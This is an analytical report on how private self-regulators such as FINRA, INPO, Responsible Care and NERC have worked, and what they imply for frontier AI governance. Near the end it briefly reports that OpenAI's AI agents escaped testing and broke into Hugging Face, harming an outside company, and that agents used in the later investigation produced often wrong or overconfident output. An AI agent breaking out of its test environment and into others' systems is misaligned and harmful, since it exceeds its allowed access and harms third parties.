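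The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made exchanges register with the new SEC and adopt rules for punishing dishonest members. Disciplining members became a legal duty, and an exchange that neglected it could lose its registration. Congress still left the daily work to the exchanges. According to the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later in the 1930s, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it.

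Richard Whitney was a former president of the New York exchange who had fought the 1934 Act. In 1938 he was found to have stolen from customers and from a fund for the families of dead members. Some prominent members had known for months that something was wrong and kept quiet. Douglas used the scandal to push the exchange into hiring its first paid president.

Dealers bought and sold many shares "over the counter", mostly by telephone, rather than on an exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form an association under SEC supervision, and the next year they set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Membership was voluntary, but the Act let the NASD forbid its members to give non-member dealers the discounts that members gave one another. If members sold a share to each other at $19.75 and to the public at $20, a non-member dealer had to pay $20 and could hardly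 resell it at a profit. Without the statute, competitors who agreed on such a rule would have risked an antitrust case.

By the 1970s the SEC's powers over private regulators had proved too severe for most offences. It could take away a regulator's registration or use its rule-making powers, and it rarely did either. Amendments to the Exchange Act in 1975 gave it milder penalties, such as censure. They also let it rewrite the private bodies' rules and required its approval for most new ones. The NASD and the exchanges now had to enforce federal securities law against their members, as well as their own rules.

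Until 1983, a broker could avoid the NASD by registering with the SEC alone. Congress then required almost every broker dealing with the public to join an association. The NASD was the only one available, so a firm it expelled had to leave the business.

In 2007 the NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of its member firms and became FINRA. Until then, both bodies had regulated about 200 large firms. NASD members had to approve changes to the by-laws, and the NASD offered each member $35,000 from the expected savings.

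### How FINRA works now

FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. More than 630,000 people who work for these firms must also register with FINRA. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives its operating revenue as $1.66 billion. About 60% of that came from regulatory fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's income and trading. Unlike members of a voluntary body, FINRA's members cannot withhold these fees when they dislike a decision. FINRA's board must file any fee change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. In 2025 the board returned $150 million to members.

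FINRA budgets as though it will collect no fines, and it can spend any it does collect only on certain purposes, such as better surveillance and investor education. It therefore has little financial reason either to fine a firm or to avoid fining one.

In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 examinations of firms chosen by risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint or tip. Members must hand over their records and answer questions under oath if FINRA asks. FINRA cannot compel outsiders, such as a member's bank, to do the same.

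If an examiner finds a violation and the firm will not settle, FINRA's lawyers file a complaint. The case goes to a panel, normally a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce the penalty but cannot increase it, and a customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient has no right of appeal.

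A FINRA fine normally doesn't take effect until the SEC has ruled on it. Expulsions traditionally took effect before the SEC ruled, but in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* a federal appeals court decided provisionally that FINRA probably can't carry out a fast-track expulsion until the SEC has ruled.

FINRA now expels very few firms. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) gives yearly averages for 2004 to 2008. The table compares these with FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 and its figures for 2025, including the total in FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The fines for 2020 to 2024 include illegal profits that firms had to give up.

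| Year | Firms expelled | People barred | Fines ($ million) | Restitution to customers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–08, average | 21 | 433 | 97.4 | 105.0 |
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 60.7 | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 97.9 | 47.0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 64.4 | 26.2 |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 103.2 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 75.6 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 74.2 | 17.1 |

The number of member firms fell by about a third between 2008 and 2025, far too little to explain the fall in expulsions. Firms may be behaving better, and FINRA may be settling more problems informally. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* describes a shift from punishing firms towards getting them to fix what went wrong.

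Critics say FINRA is lenient, at least towards large firms. Kahn notes that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, told reporters that some big brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives at small firms think FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back. Both complaints could be right. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* include a $20 million fine for a unit of the Swiss bank UBS and the expulsion of a much smaller firm, Reid & Rudiger. Nearly every member of an AI body would be large, so FINRA's readiness to expel small brokers is weak evidence of how such a body would treat Google.

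### The missing price quotes on Nasdaq

Until the late 1990s, American share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, the electronic market that the NASD both owned and regulated, investors bought from dealers at one price and sold to them at a lower one. The dealers kept the difference, called the spread.

The finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined price quotes from 1991 for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Odd eighths were common for similar stocks on the New York exchange. As long as Nasdaq dealers used only even eighths, the spread between their buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread were a single eighth.

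The professors suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported this in May 1994, and dealers in the shares of Microsoft and several other large companies began to quote odd eighths almost overnight. Spreads on those shares fell by nearly half.

In its 1996 report on the NASD, the SEC confirmed most of the professors' suspicions, using thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls. Dealers who narrowed a spread received complaints from other dealers, some of whom then refused to trade with them. The SEC also found that on Instinet, a private trading system closed to ordinary investors, the same dealers quoted the same shares in odd and even eighths about equally, so nothing about the shares themselves had made odd eighths impractical.

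The NASD had known about the practice since at least June 1990, when members of its Trading Committee discussed it in front of NASD staff and decided to leave it to a trade association. In 1992 a senior executive described it in a memo to the NASD's management and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD did not investigate, and it responded to Christie and Schultz's study with public denials and research meant to discredit it. The SEC also found a contract that let the NASD stop an outside economist from publishing results by paying $1,000.

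The Nasdaq dealers had great influence over their regulator. Their firms held most of the seats on Nasdaq's board and its important committees, and NASD staff needed a committee's permission to bring a disciplinary case. The NASD pursued smaller firms that made heavy use of Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, which the dealers disliked. It listed a telephone number for reporting violations of the system's rules and delayed some applications from firms that seemed likely to use the system. Membership was compulsory by then, so those firms could not do business without the NASD. Dealers who refused to honour their quotes usually risked no more than a warning or a small fine.

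In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The NASD had already separated its regulatory arm from Nasdaq and given people from outside the industry a majority on its board. It now agreed to end members' veto over disciplinary cases, have professional hearing officers preside over those cases, and spend an extra $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle private lawsuits.

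### What FINRA missed at Madoff and Stanford

These reforms did not make the regulator good at detecting fraud. Bernard Madoff ran a respected share-dealing firm and, on a separate floor, a fake investment service that paid earlier clients with later clients' money. FINRA and the NASD had examined the dealing business at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, his clients thought they had about $64 billion with him, much of it fictitious profit.

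FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to investigate. In their report, Bowsher and colleagues stressed that FINRA had no authority over investment advisers, whom the SEC regulated directly. Madoff had hidden his advisory business from FINRA's examiners, and the SEC had not passed on the complaints it received about that business. Madoff's brother had been vice-chair of the NASD's board, and other relatives had sat on its committees. The governors found no sign that these ties had led to lenient treatment of the firm, although they interviewed only FINRA's own staff.

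FINRA's examiners had nevertheless come across a clue. A small brokerage called Cohmad, which worked from Madoff's offices, received more than 90% of its income from his firm. Cohmad said the money was for carrying out trades, so the amount should have varied with the number of trades. Instead, the payment was exactly $581,150.17 in each of eight months in 2005. The examiners saw records of large, regular payments and did not investigate them.

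The governors criticised FINRA's "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and told it to check some of that data with banks and auditors. Examiners would be just as dependent on an AI developer if they read only its own account of its tests.

Some lawyers rejected FINRA's claim that it had lacked authority. InvestmentNews' *Finra had authority in Madoff matter, legal eagles say* quotes one who pointed out that a compensation fund for brokers' customers was preparing to pay Madoff's victims. If the victims were a broker's customers, FINRA arguably had authority over how he treated them. The SEC undoubtedly had authority over advisers, and it missed the fraud too. A review published by the SEC (2009) found that its examiners had not used an independent source to check whether Madoff's trades had happened. So wider powers would have helped FINRA only if its examiners had also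 checked what Madoff told them.

The Stanford case is more embarrassing for FINRA. Allen Stanford sold certificates of deposit, a kind of savings product, from his bank in Antigua through an American brokerage that was a member of the NASD. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings of fraud from at least five sources. One was the SEC, which called the promised returns "too good to be true" in a five-page letter. The NASD's Dallas office cut its investigation short because it doubted that the certificates counted as securities. The NASD eventually fined the brokerage $10,000 over its advertising.

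In 2008 FINRA's office in Boca Raton, Florida, took up the case under essentially the same rules. Its examiners searched for people who worked for both the brokerage and Stanford's other companies, since FINRA could question them about those outside jobs. They interviewed former employees and organised six unannounced inspections on a single day in January 2009. The director of the Dallas office could not explain why her staff had not done the same. The brokerage's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in late 2004. When the SEC stopped the scheme in February 2009, the total was about $7.2 billion, and most of the money was gone.

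### Brokers who offend and find another job

Most misconduct is on a smaller scale. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2016), Egan, Matvos and Seru collected FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. The records include 23 types of disclosure, some of which do not indicate wrongdoing. The economists counted only six as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

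About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and those who did were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The median payment to a customer was $40,000. Rates varied widely between firms. About one adviser in 36 had a record at USAA Financial Advisors, compared with more than one in seven at Oppenheimer.

Employers did punish offenders. About half of the offenders had left their jobs by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs after misconduct found work elsewhere in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders than usual.

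FINRA publishes these records, so firms could hardly claim not to know whom they were hiring. FINRA could also have barred more offenders. It bars a few hundred people a year, out of more than 600,000. However, a single settled complaint may not justify ending a career. The study also cannot show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA.

Egan and colleagues found similar patterns among advisers registered with the SEC. But 84% of active SEC-registered advisers were also registered with FINRA, so this is only weak evidence that direct public regulation works no better than FINRA's.

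FINRA later gained the power to label a high-risk brokerage as "restricted", which warns investors off. Kahn cites an analysis by the consultancy SLCG, which thought at least 13 brokerages deserved the label, but FINRA did not apply it to any in the first year.

### How auditors lost the right to police themselves

Auditors of public companies regulated themselves with much less help from the law. Until 2002 their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the standards for audits, and large audit firms reviewed one another every three years. The institute could expel members but could not stop them from practising, because the states issued the licences. The profession also funded the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the reviews. When the SEC asked the board in 2000 to check whether audit firms obeyed the rules on independence from their clients,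 the profession refused to fund the work.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Around the time of the collapse, another large firm, Deloitte, finished its regular review of Andersen and approved Andersen's quality controls.

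The oversight board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself. That July, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It is a private corporation by law, but the SEC appoints its five members, of whom no more than two may be accountants. Listed companies pay most of its costs. It can inspect audit firms, fine them and bar them from auditing listed companies. It survived a constitutional challenge in 2010 with one change.

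The new board's inspectors have been much harsher on the firms than the firms were on each other. They found that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the average audit is probably better.

Audit firms have still found ways to influence their inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people it had hired from the board. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

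Auditors lost self-regulation within eight months of Enron's collapse, while the NASD kept its role even after failing to act for years. This was partly because the law let the SEC order the NASD to reform but gave it no similar power over the accountants' institute, so Congress had to step in. The scandals also differed in scale, since Enron's investors lost billions of dollars at once and Nasdaq's lost small amounts on each trade.

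### Capture, narrow powers or weak supervision

Capture explains the Nasdaq affair best. The NASD knew what the dealers were doing and had ample authority to act, because the Exchange Act specifically required it to have rules against misleading quotes. Incompetence would not explain why it was so much tougher on the small firms that the dealers disliked.

Capture is a weaker explanation for the regulator's failures over Madoff and Stanford. By then, people from outside the industry had held a majority on its board for years, and nobody has shown that the Dallas staff had a reason to protect Stanford. Narrow powers did hamper FINRA, but its Boca Raton office achieved much more with the same powers. Poor training and too much trust in members' records explain more of the failures.

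The SEC also supervised the NASD weakly. A 1963 official study had already described over-the-counter dealers setting wide spreads and failing to honor their quotes. In 1975 the SEC gained the power to punish private regulators without closing them, but its 1996 report lists only four recent cases in which it used that power. The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market.

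The threat of punishment by the SEC seems to have made the NASD stricter before its structure changed. By its own figures, the NASD brought six cases for dishonoured quotes from 1991 to 1994 against firms that also belonged to the New York exchange, a group that included the largest dealers. In 1995, after the SEC had begun to investigate, the NASD brought 13. Membership had been compulsory throughout, and outsiders did not gain a majority on the board until 1996. Newspapers and private lawsuits were also adding to the pressure.

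The SEC opened its formal inquiry only after Christie and Schultz's study became public. They did not need access to the NASD's files because researchers could get a record of dealers' quotes. If an AI body wanted outsiders to catch its mistakes in the same way, it would have to publish test results detailed enough for them to compare developers.

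## Private safety rules in nuclear power, chemicals and the electricity grid

A reactor accident, a gas leak or a failed power line can harm people who never dealt with the firm responsible, whereas a broker who cheats mostly hurts his own clients. The rest of the industry may also face public anger or new regulation. The American nuclear, chemical and electricity industries all responded to disasters by writing safety rules for themselves. A public regulator backed the nuclear rules from the start. The chemical rules had no legal penalties, and the electricity rules gained them only after a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people.

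### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The companies feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute takes its title, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this idea.

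INPO regularly sends a team to each plant, including staff borrowed from other utilities. The team watches operators at work and compares what it sees with written objectives, such as supervisors noticing and correcting sloppy habits. It reports to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting, and INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO inspects plants with poor grades again sooner and makes extra visits in between. It cannot fine anyone, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Once a year, its president shows the utilities' chief executives every plant's score in a closed meeting.

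### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Rees describes at length how this worked on the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's own account is in a confidential letter that its president, Zack Pate, sent to the utility's board in January 1988. The utility's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors (Austin, 1988).

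INPO warned the utility's two most senior executives in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later Pate told them that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant its worst grade. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate wrote to them again. After an inspection in October 1986, INPO improved the grade to 4 but still blamed poor supervision of the operators for many incidents.

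Late that year the utility hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room staff behave more professionally. The engineers found operators asleep on duty. When telling management had no effect, they went to the NRC. Murley (1988), in *Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, says the agency confirmed the allegations in March 1987. On 31 March it ordered the company to stop running the reactors. NRC staff later proposed penalties against individual operators as well as the company, as Stello (1988) explained to the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

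The company still treated the affair as a problem with one plant's operators. In December it refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The interviews described everybody in the control room being asleep at once. They also described video games, fights with rubber bands and paper balls, and a quality inspector whom the shift threw out of the control room and laughed at.

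In his letter to the board, Pate blamed head office. He wrote that moving the same managers to new positions would change little, and that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the NRC and the other utilities that owned shares in the plant. Austin told the NRC that the company accepted full responsibility but saw "no new substantive issues" in the letter. Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, left within months. Everett's successor, Joseph Paquette, was soon reporting to the NRC on preparations to restart the plant, and the first reactor restarted in 1989.

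The change in leadership was a success for peer pressure, as Rees says, but INPO had been giving the same warnings in private since 1984 with little effect. Pate's letter succeeded after the NRC had kept the plant shut for nine months, at great expense to its owners, and the company needed the agency's permission to reopen. INPO had also raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. The sleeping was discovered because outside engineers went to the government.

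### The regulator, the insurer and the cost of secrecy

Rees believed that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, attribute much of this reduction to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO seldom had to call on the NRC. According to King and Lenox, by 2000 INPO had chosen only twice to show the NRC its assessment of a plant.

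Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, added to the pressure by requiring Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to let INPO send the insurer every inspection report. The utility needed insurance because the NRC requires reactor owners to insure against damage to their own sites. The NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1988) records that the agency raised the minimum cover in August 1987.

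Outsiders learn very little from this system. In January 1986 INPO told Philadelphia Electric's executives that their plant was in its lowest category, but did not tell the people who lived nearby. Even the plant's co-owners, all of them INPO members, received Pate's letter only because he asked the company to send it. By then a consumer group had sued the NRC for reports that INPO had given it. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material.

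Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but it makes INPO's performance hard to judge. American reactors have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since 1980, but the NRC tightened its own requirements over the same period, and there are no non-members to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that this lack of a comparison group is common in industries with few firms, where almost all of them adopt a programme at once. They studied the chemical industry partly because many of its firms stayed out of its programme.

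### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

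The chemical manufacturers' association launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s. It required every member to adopt the programme, though membership was voluntary. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices and specified procedures rather than results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices.

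Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for neglecting the codes.

Companies neglected even the easy parts of the programme. It required them to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies, so in 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to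 supply the information.

### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so researchers could check what Responsible Care achieved. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care grew from 130 member firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and its members owned about a third of the plants.

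They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus the prediction, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. A positive score meant a firm was dirtier than others of its size and type.

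Large firms, well-known firms and firms with positive scores were more likely to join. Members fell behind after 1990 because non-members began to cut their emissions faster, while members improved at about the same rate as before. But the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it can easily miss a real effect. Overall, they found no sign that membership helped, and less certain evidence that it did harm.

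The data also had weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. King and Lenox estimated plant sizes in earlier years from the changes in output that plants reported to the EPA. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger distrust these figures, because a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

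Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It tries to address a more basic problem, which is that firms choose whether to join, and those that expect trouble cutting pollution may be keener to do so. It therefore uses influences on a firm's decision that should not affect pollution at a particular plant. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant may become a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

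They estimated by this method that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that a company such as Dow does not use what it learns in New Jersey to reduce its pollution in Louisiana. If it does, the study probably makes Responsible Care look better than it was.

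The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average difference in most comparisons, but in a few, members' air pollution relative to plant size was 7% to 9% higher.

King and Lenox suggest that membership could make a firm dirtier because campaigners and regulators find it harder to tell clean firms from dirty ones when both belong to the same programme. A dirty member can then put less effort into cutting pollution, while campaigners and regulators may turn their attention to non-members. That attention would also explain why non-members improved faster after 1990.

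The same programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year. Companies apparently followed the rules that also protected them. An explosion destroys a firm's own equipment and can kill its workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The benefit may not have lasted, because Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010.

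### Adding an outside auditor

King later argued that successful programmes need outside coercion and impartial checks on compliance, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The chemical industry added impartial checks. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and begun third-party verification of plant security, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which reported the industry's reply to the research. From 2005 all members had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

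Certification seems to have made little difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. They suggest that plants already had reasons to prevent accidents, so auditors had little to add. That cannot explain the emissions result. A more likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a company with a modest target could pass if it had good practices for meeting it.

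### How Ohio blacked out New York

Power companies across the eastern United States and Canada share one grid, so a failure on one company's lines can cut off another's customers. After a large blackout in the north-east in 1965, utilities formed the body that became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). It wrote rules for operating the grid but could not penalise a company that broke them.

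On 14 August 2003, computers failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and its operators lost their alarms. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's main lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The operators did not understand what was happening in time to reduce the load on the remaining lines. Soon after 4 p.m. the failure spread to eight states and Ontario. Some Americans had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

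The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) that the companies could have prevented the blackout. CBS News reported that the Ohio company and others had "largely ignored" many of the voluntary rules. The investigators found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

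A utility that trims its trees and trains its operators pays the full cost every year, but much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. Households could not punish FirstEnergy by switching to another grid. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory and penalise violations. The White House and politicians from both parties already supported this, but Congress took two years after the blackout to pass the law.

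### What the 2005 law changed

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one private organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC, which changed the last word of its name from Council to Corporation. The first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. NERC now works as follows:

1. Industry experts draft a standard, and companies with an interest in the grid vote on it.
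2. NERC's independent board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which approves it or sends it back.
3. Regional bodies audit companies and propose penalties for violations, which can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.
4. NERC reviews the penalty and files it with FERC. It takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to examine it.

FERC can also penalise companies directly. The investigators had wanted NERC's income not to depend on the goodwill of the companies it oversees. NERC now collects fees that ultimately come from electricity users, under a budget that FERC approves. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* also records changes to NERC's governance.

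Companies can no longer treat the rules as advice. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a blackout in 2008. It is harder to tell whether the grid has become more reliable. The north-east has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but 38 years passed between the 1965 blackout and that one, so two decades without another are weak evidence of improvement. A better test would count the smaller failures that a particular rule covers, such as lines touching trees, but utilities began reporting those nationally only after the 2003 blackout, so there is no good baseline.

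NERC has been able to fine companies since 2007, but it had no adequate rule on winter preparation to enforce when power stations in Texas froze in February 2011 and again in February 2021. After the first freeze, officials recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC published guidance instead of a binding standard. In the second, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. The first binding standards for cold weather took effect in 2023.

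### When companies keep their promises

Chemical companies and utilities often failed to keep their own rules when nobody could punish them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones followed through on a commitment to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to, which suggests that a voluntary programme has the least effect on the firms that most need to change.

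Short and Toffel also found that plants kept their commitments more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which complicates the case for penalties. A company that makes a promise under threat may care mainly about ending the threat. Regulators may therefore get more from frequent inspections than from demanding promises, although Short and Toffel still conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

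In all three industries, a visible accident and a shared reputation were enough to create a private body, but not to make chemical companies cut pollution faster or utilities follow the grid rules. INPO was backed by a regulator that could close plants, and it had other advantages. In the 1980s about 50 utilities ran reactors, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room and know whose plant was worst. Most of them also had local monopolies, so a utility that spent heavily on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. A single industry can't show how much each of these advantages mattered. Legal force alone did not guarantee strict rules in Texas, or for investors when the brokers' regulator ignored its members' price quotes.

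### How far frontier AI resembles each industry

| | Nuclear power, 1980s | Chemicals, 1990s | Electricity since 2007 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the industry | About 50 | About 1,500, roughly a tenth of them members | More than 1,000 | Perhaps a dozen |
| Competition for customers | Little | Strong | Varies by region | Strong |
| Who could punish a breach of the private rules | The NRC, if the breach also made a plant unsafe | The association, by expulsion | NERC and FERC | Nobody directly, though the FTC could pursue a deceptive promise |
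| What outsiders could check | Very little | Each plant's toxic emissions | Some outages and penalties | Mostly what developers choose to publish |

Frontier AI has even fewer firms than nuclear power had, and one developer's accident could bring restrictions on all of them. Their chief executives could easily meet once a year to compare inspection results. But a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks, whereas a utility with a local monopoly could close a reactor for repairs without losing any. Losing customers would matter more to most chief executives than being embarrassed at the annual meeting. AI also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models were not based on a published safety standard.

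The chemical industry is currently the closest match to frontier AI. Under the September accord, each company designs its own controls and hires an auditor to assess them, much as chemical companies set their own targets and later hired certifiers. Google's proposed FARO would also start by auditing procedures. Results from Responsible Care suggest that such audits may do little until someone outside the company sets the target. They also suggest that developers will guard more carefully against theft of their models, which would hurt them directly, than against harm to strangers.

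Researchers discovered the weakness of Responsible Care because the law required every large plant, member or not, to report its emissions in the same form. AI developers publish different tests run under different conditions, and some of the worst incidents involve models that no outsider can use, so a study of them like King and Lenox's would be impossible today. Incident reports under the New York and California laws could eventually let researchers count incidents, if the states publish enough detail.

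The electricity grid is the best comparison for escaped AI agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, much as FirstEnergy's failure to trim trees cut off power to customers in New York. Some developers are already asking Congress for binding rules, as the utilities did before 2003. The utilities got their law only after years of waiting and a blackout that cost billions of dollars.

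## Whether competing AI developers would keep to shared limits

FirstEnergy saved a little money by not trimming its trees, and nobody could fine it for that. An AI developer that ignored a shared safety limit could gain far more. Whether it would ignore the limit depends largely on how the gain compares with the punishment it expects.

### What a breach has to cost

Let G be what a member gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that somebody detects the breach, and S the cost of the sanction that follows. A member that cares only about money complies when

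p × S > G

Suppose a developer earns $70 billion a year, or about $5.83 billion a month. Its new model has failed a safety test, and the shared limit requires it to wait 30 days while its engineers repair the safeguards. Waiting puts a tenth of the month's revenue at risk because some customers will move to a rival, so the developer gains about $0.58 billion by releasing the model anyway. If it has an even chance of escaping detection, the sanction must cost it more than about $1.17 billion to deter the release.

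The table shows how likely detection has to be before various sanctions outweigh that gain.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from a voluntary body | Close to nothing | Even certainty is not enough |
| A fine like the one Google paid the FTC in 2012 | $22.5 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| A fine of 3% of yearly turnover, the most the EU could impose on a developer this size | $2.1 billion | About 28% |
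| A 30-day ban on all sales | $5.83 billion | 10% |

The European fine looks barely adequate. With a 50% chance of detection, it would be too small if the delay put more than 18% of the month's revenue at risk, or if the European Commission imposed only half the maximum.

The chance of detection also depends on the rule. A model's release is public, but outsiders may not know that the model failed a test first. Limits on training or internal use are much harder to police. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident.

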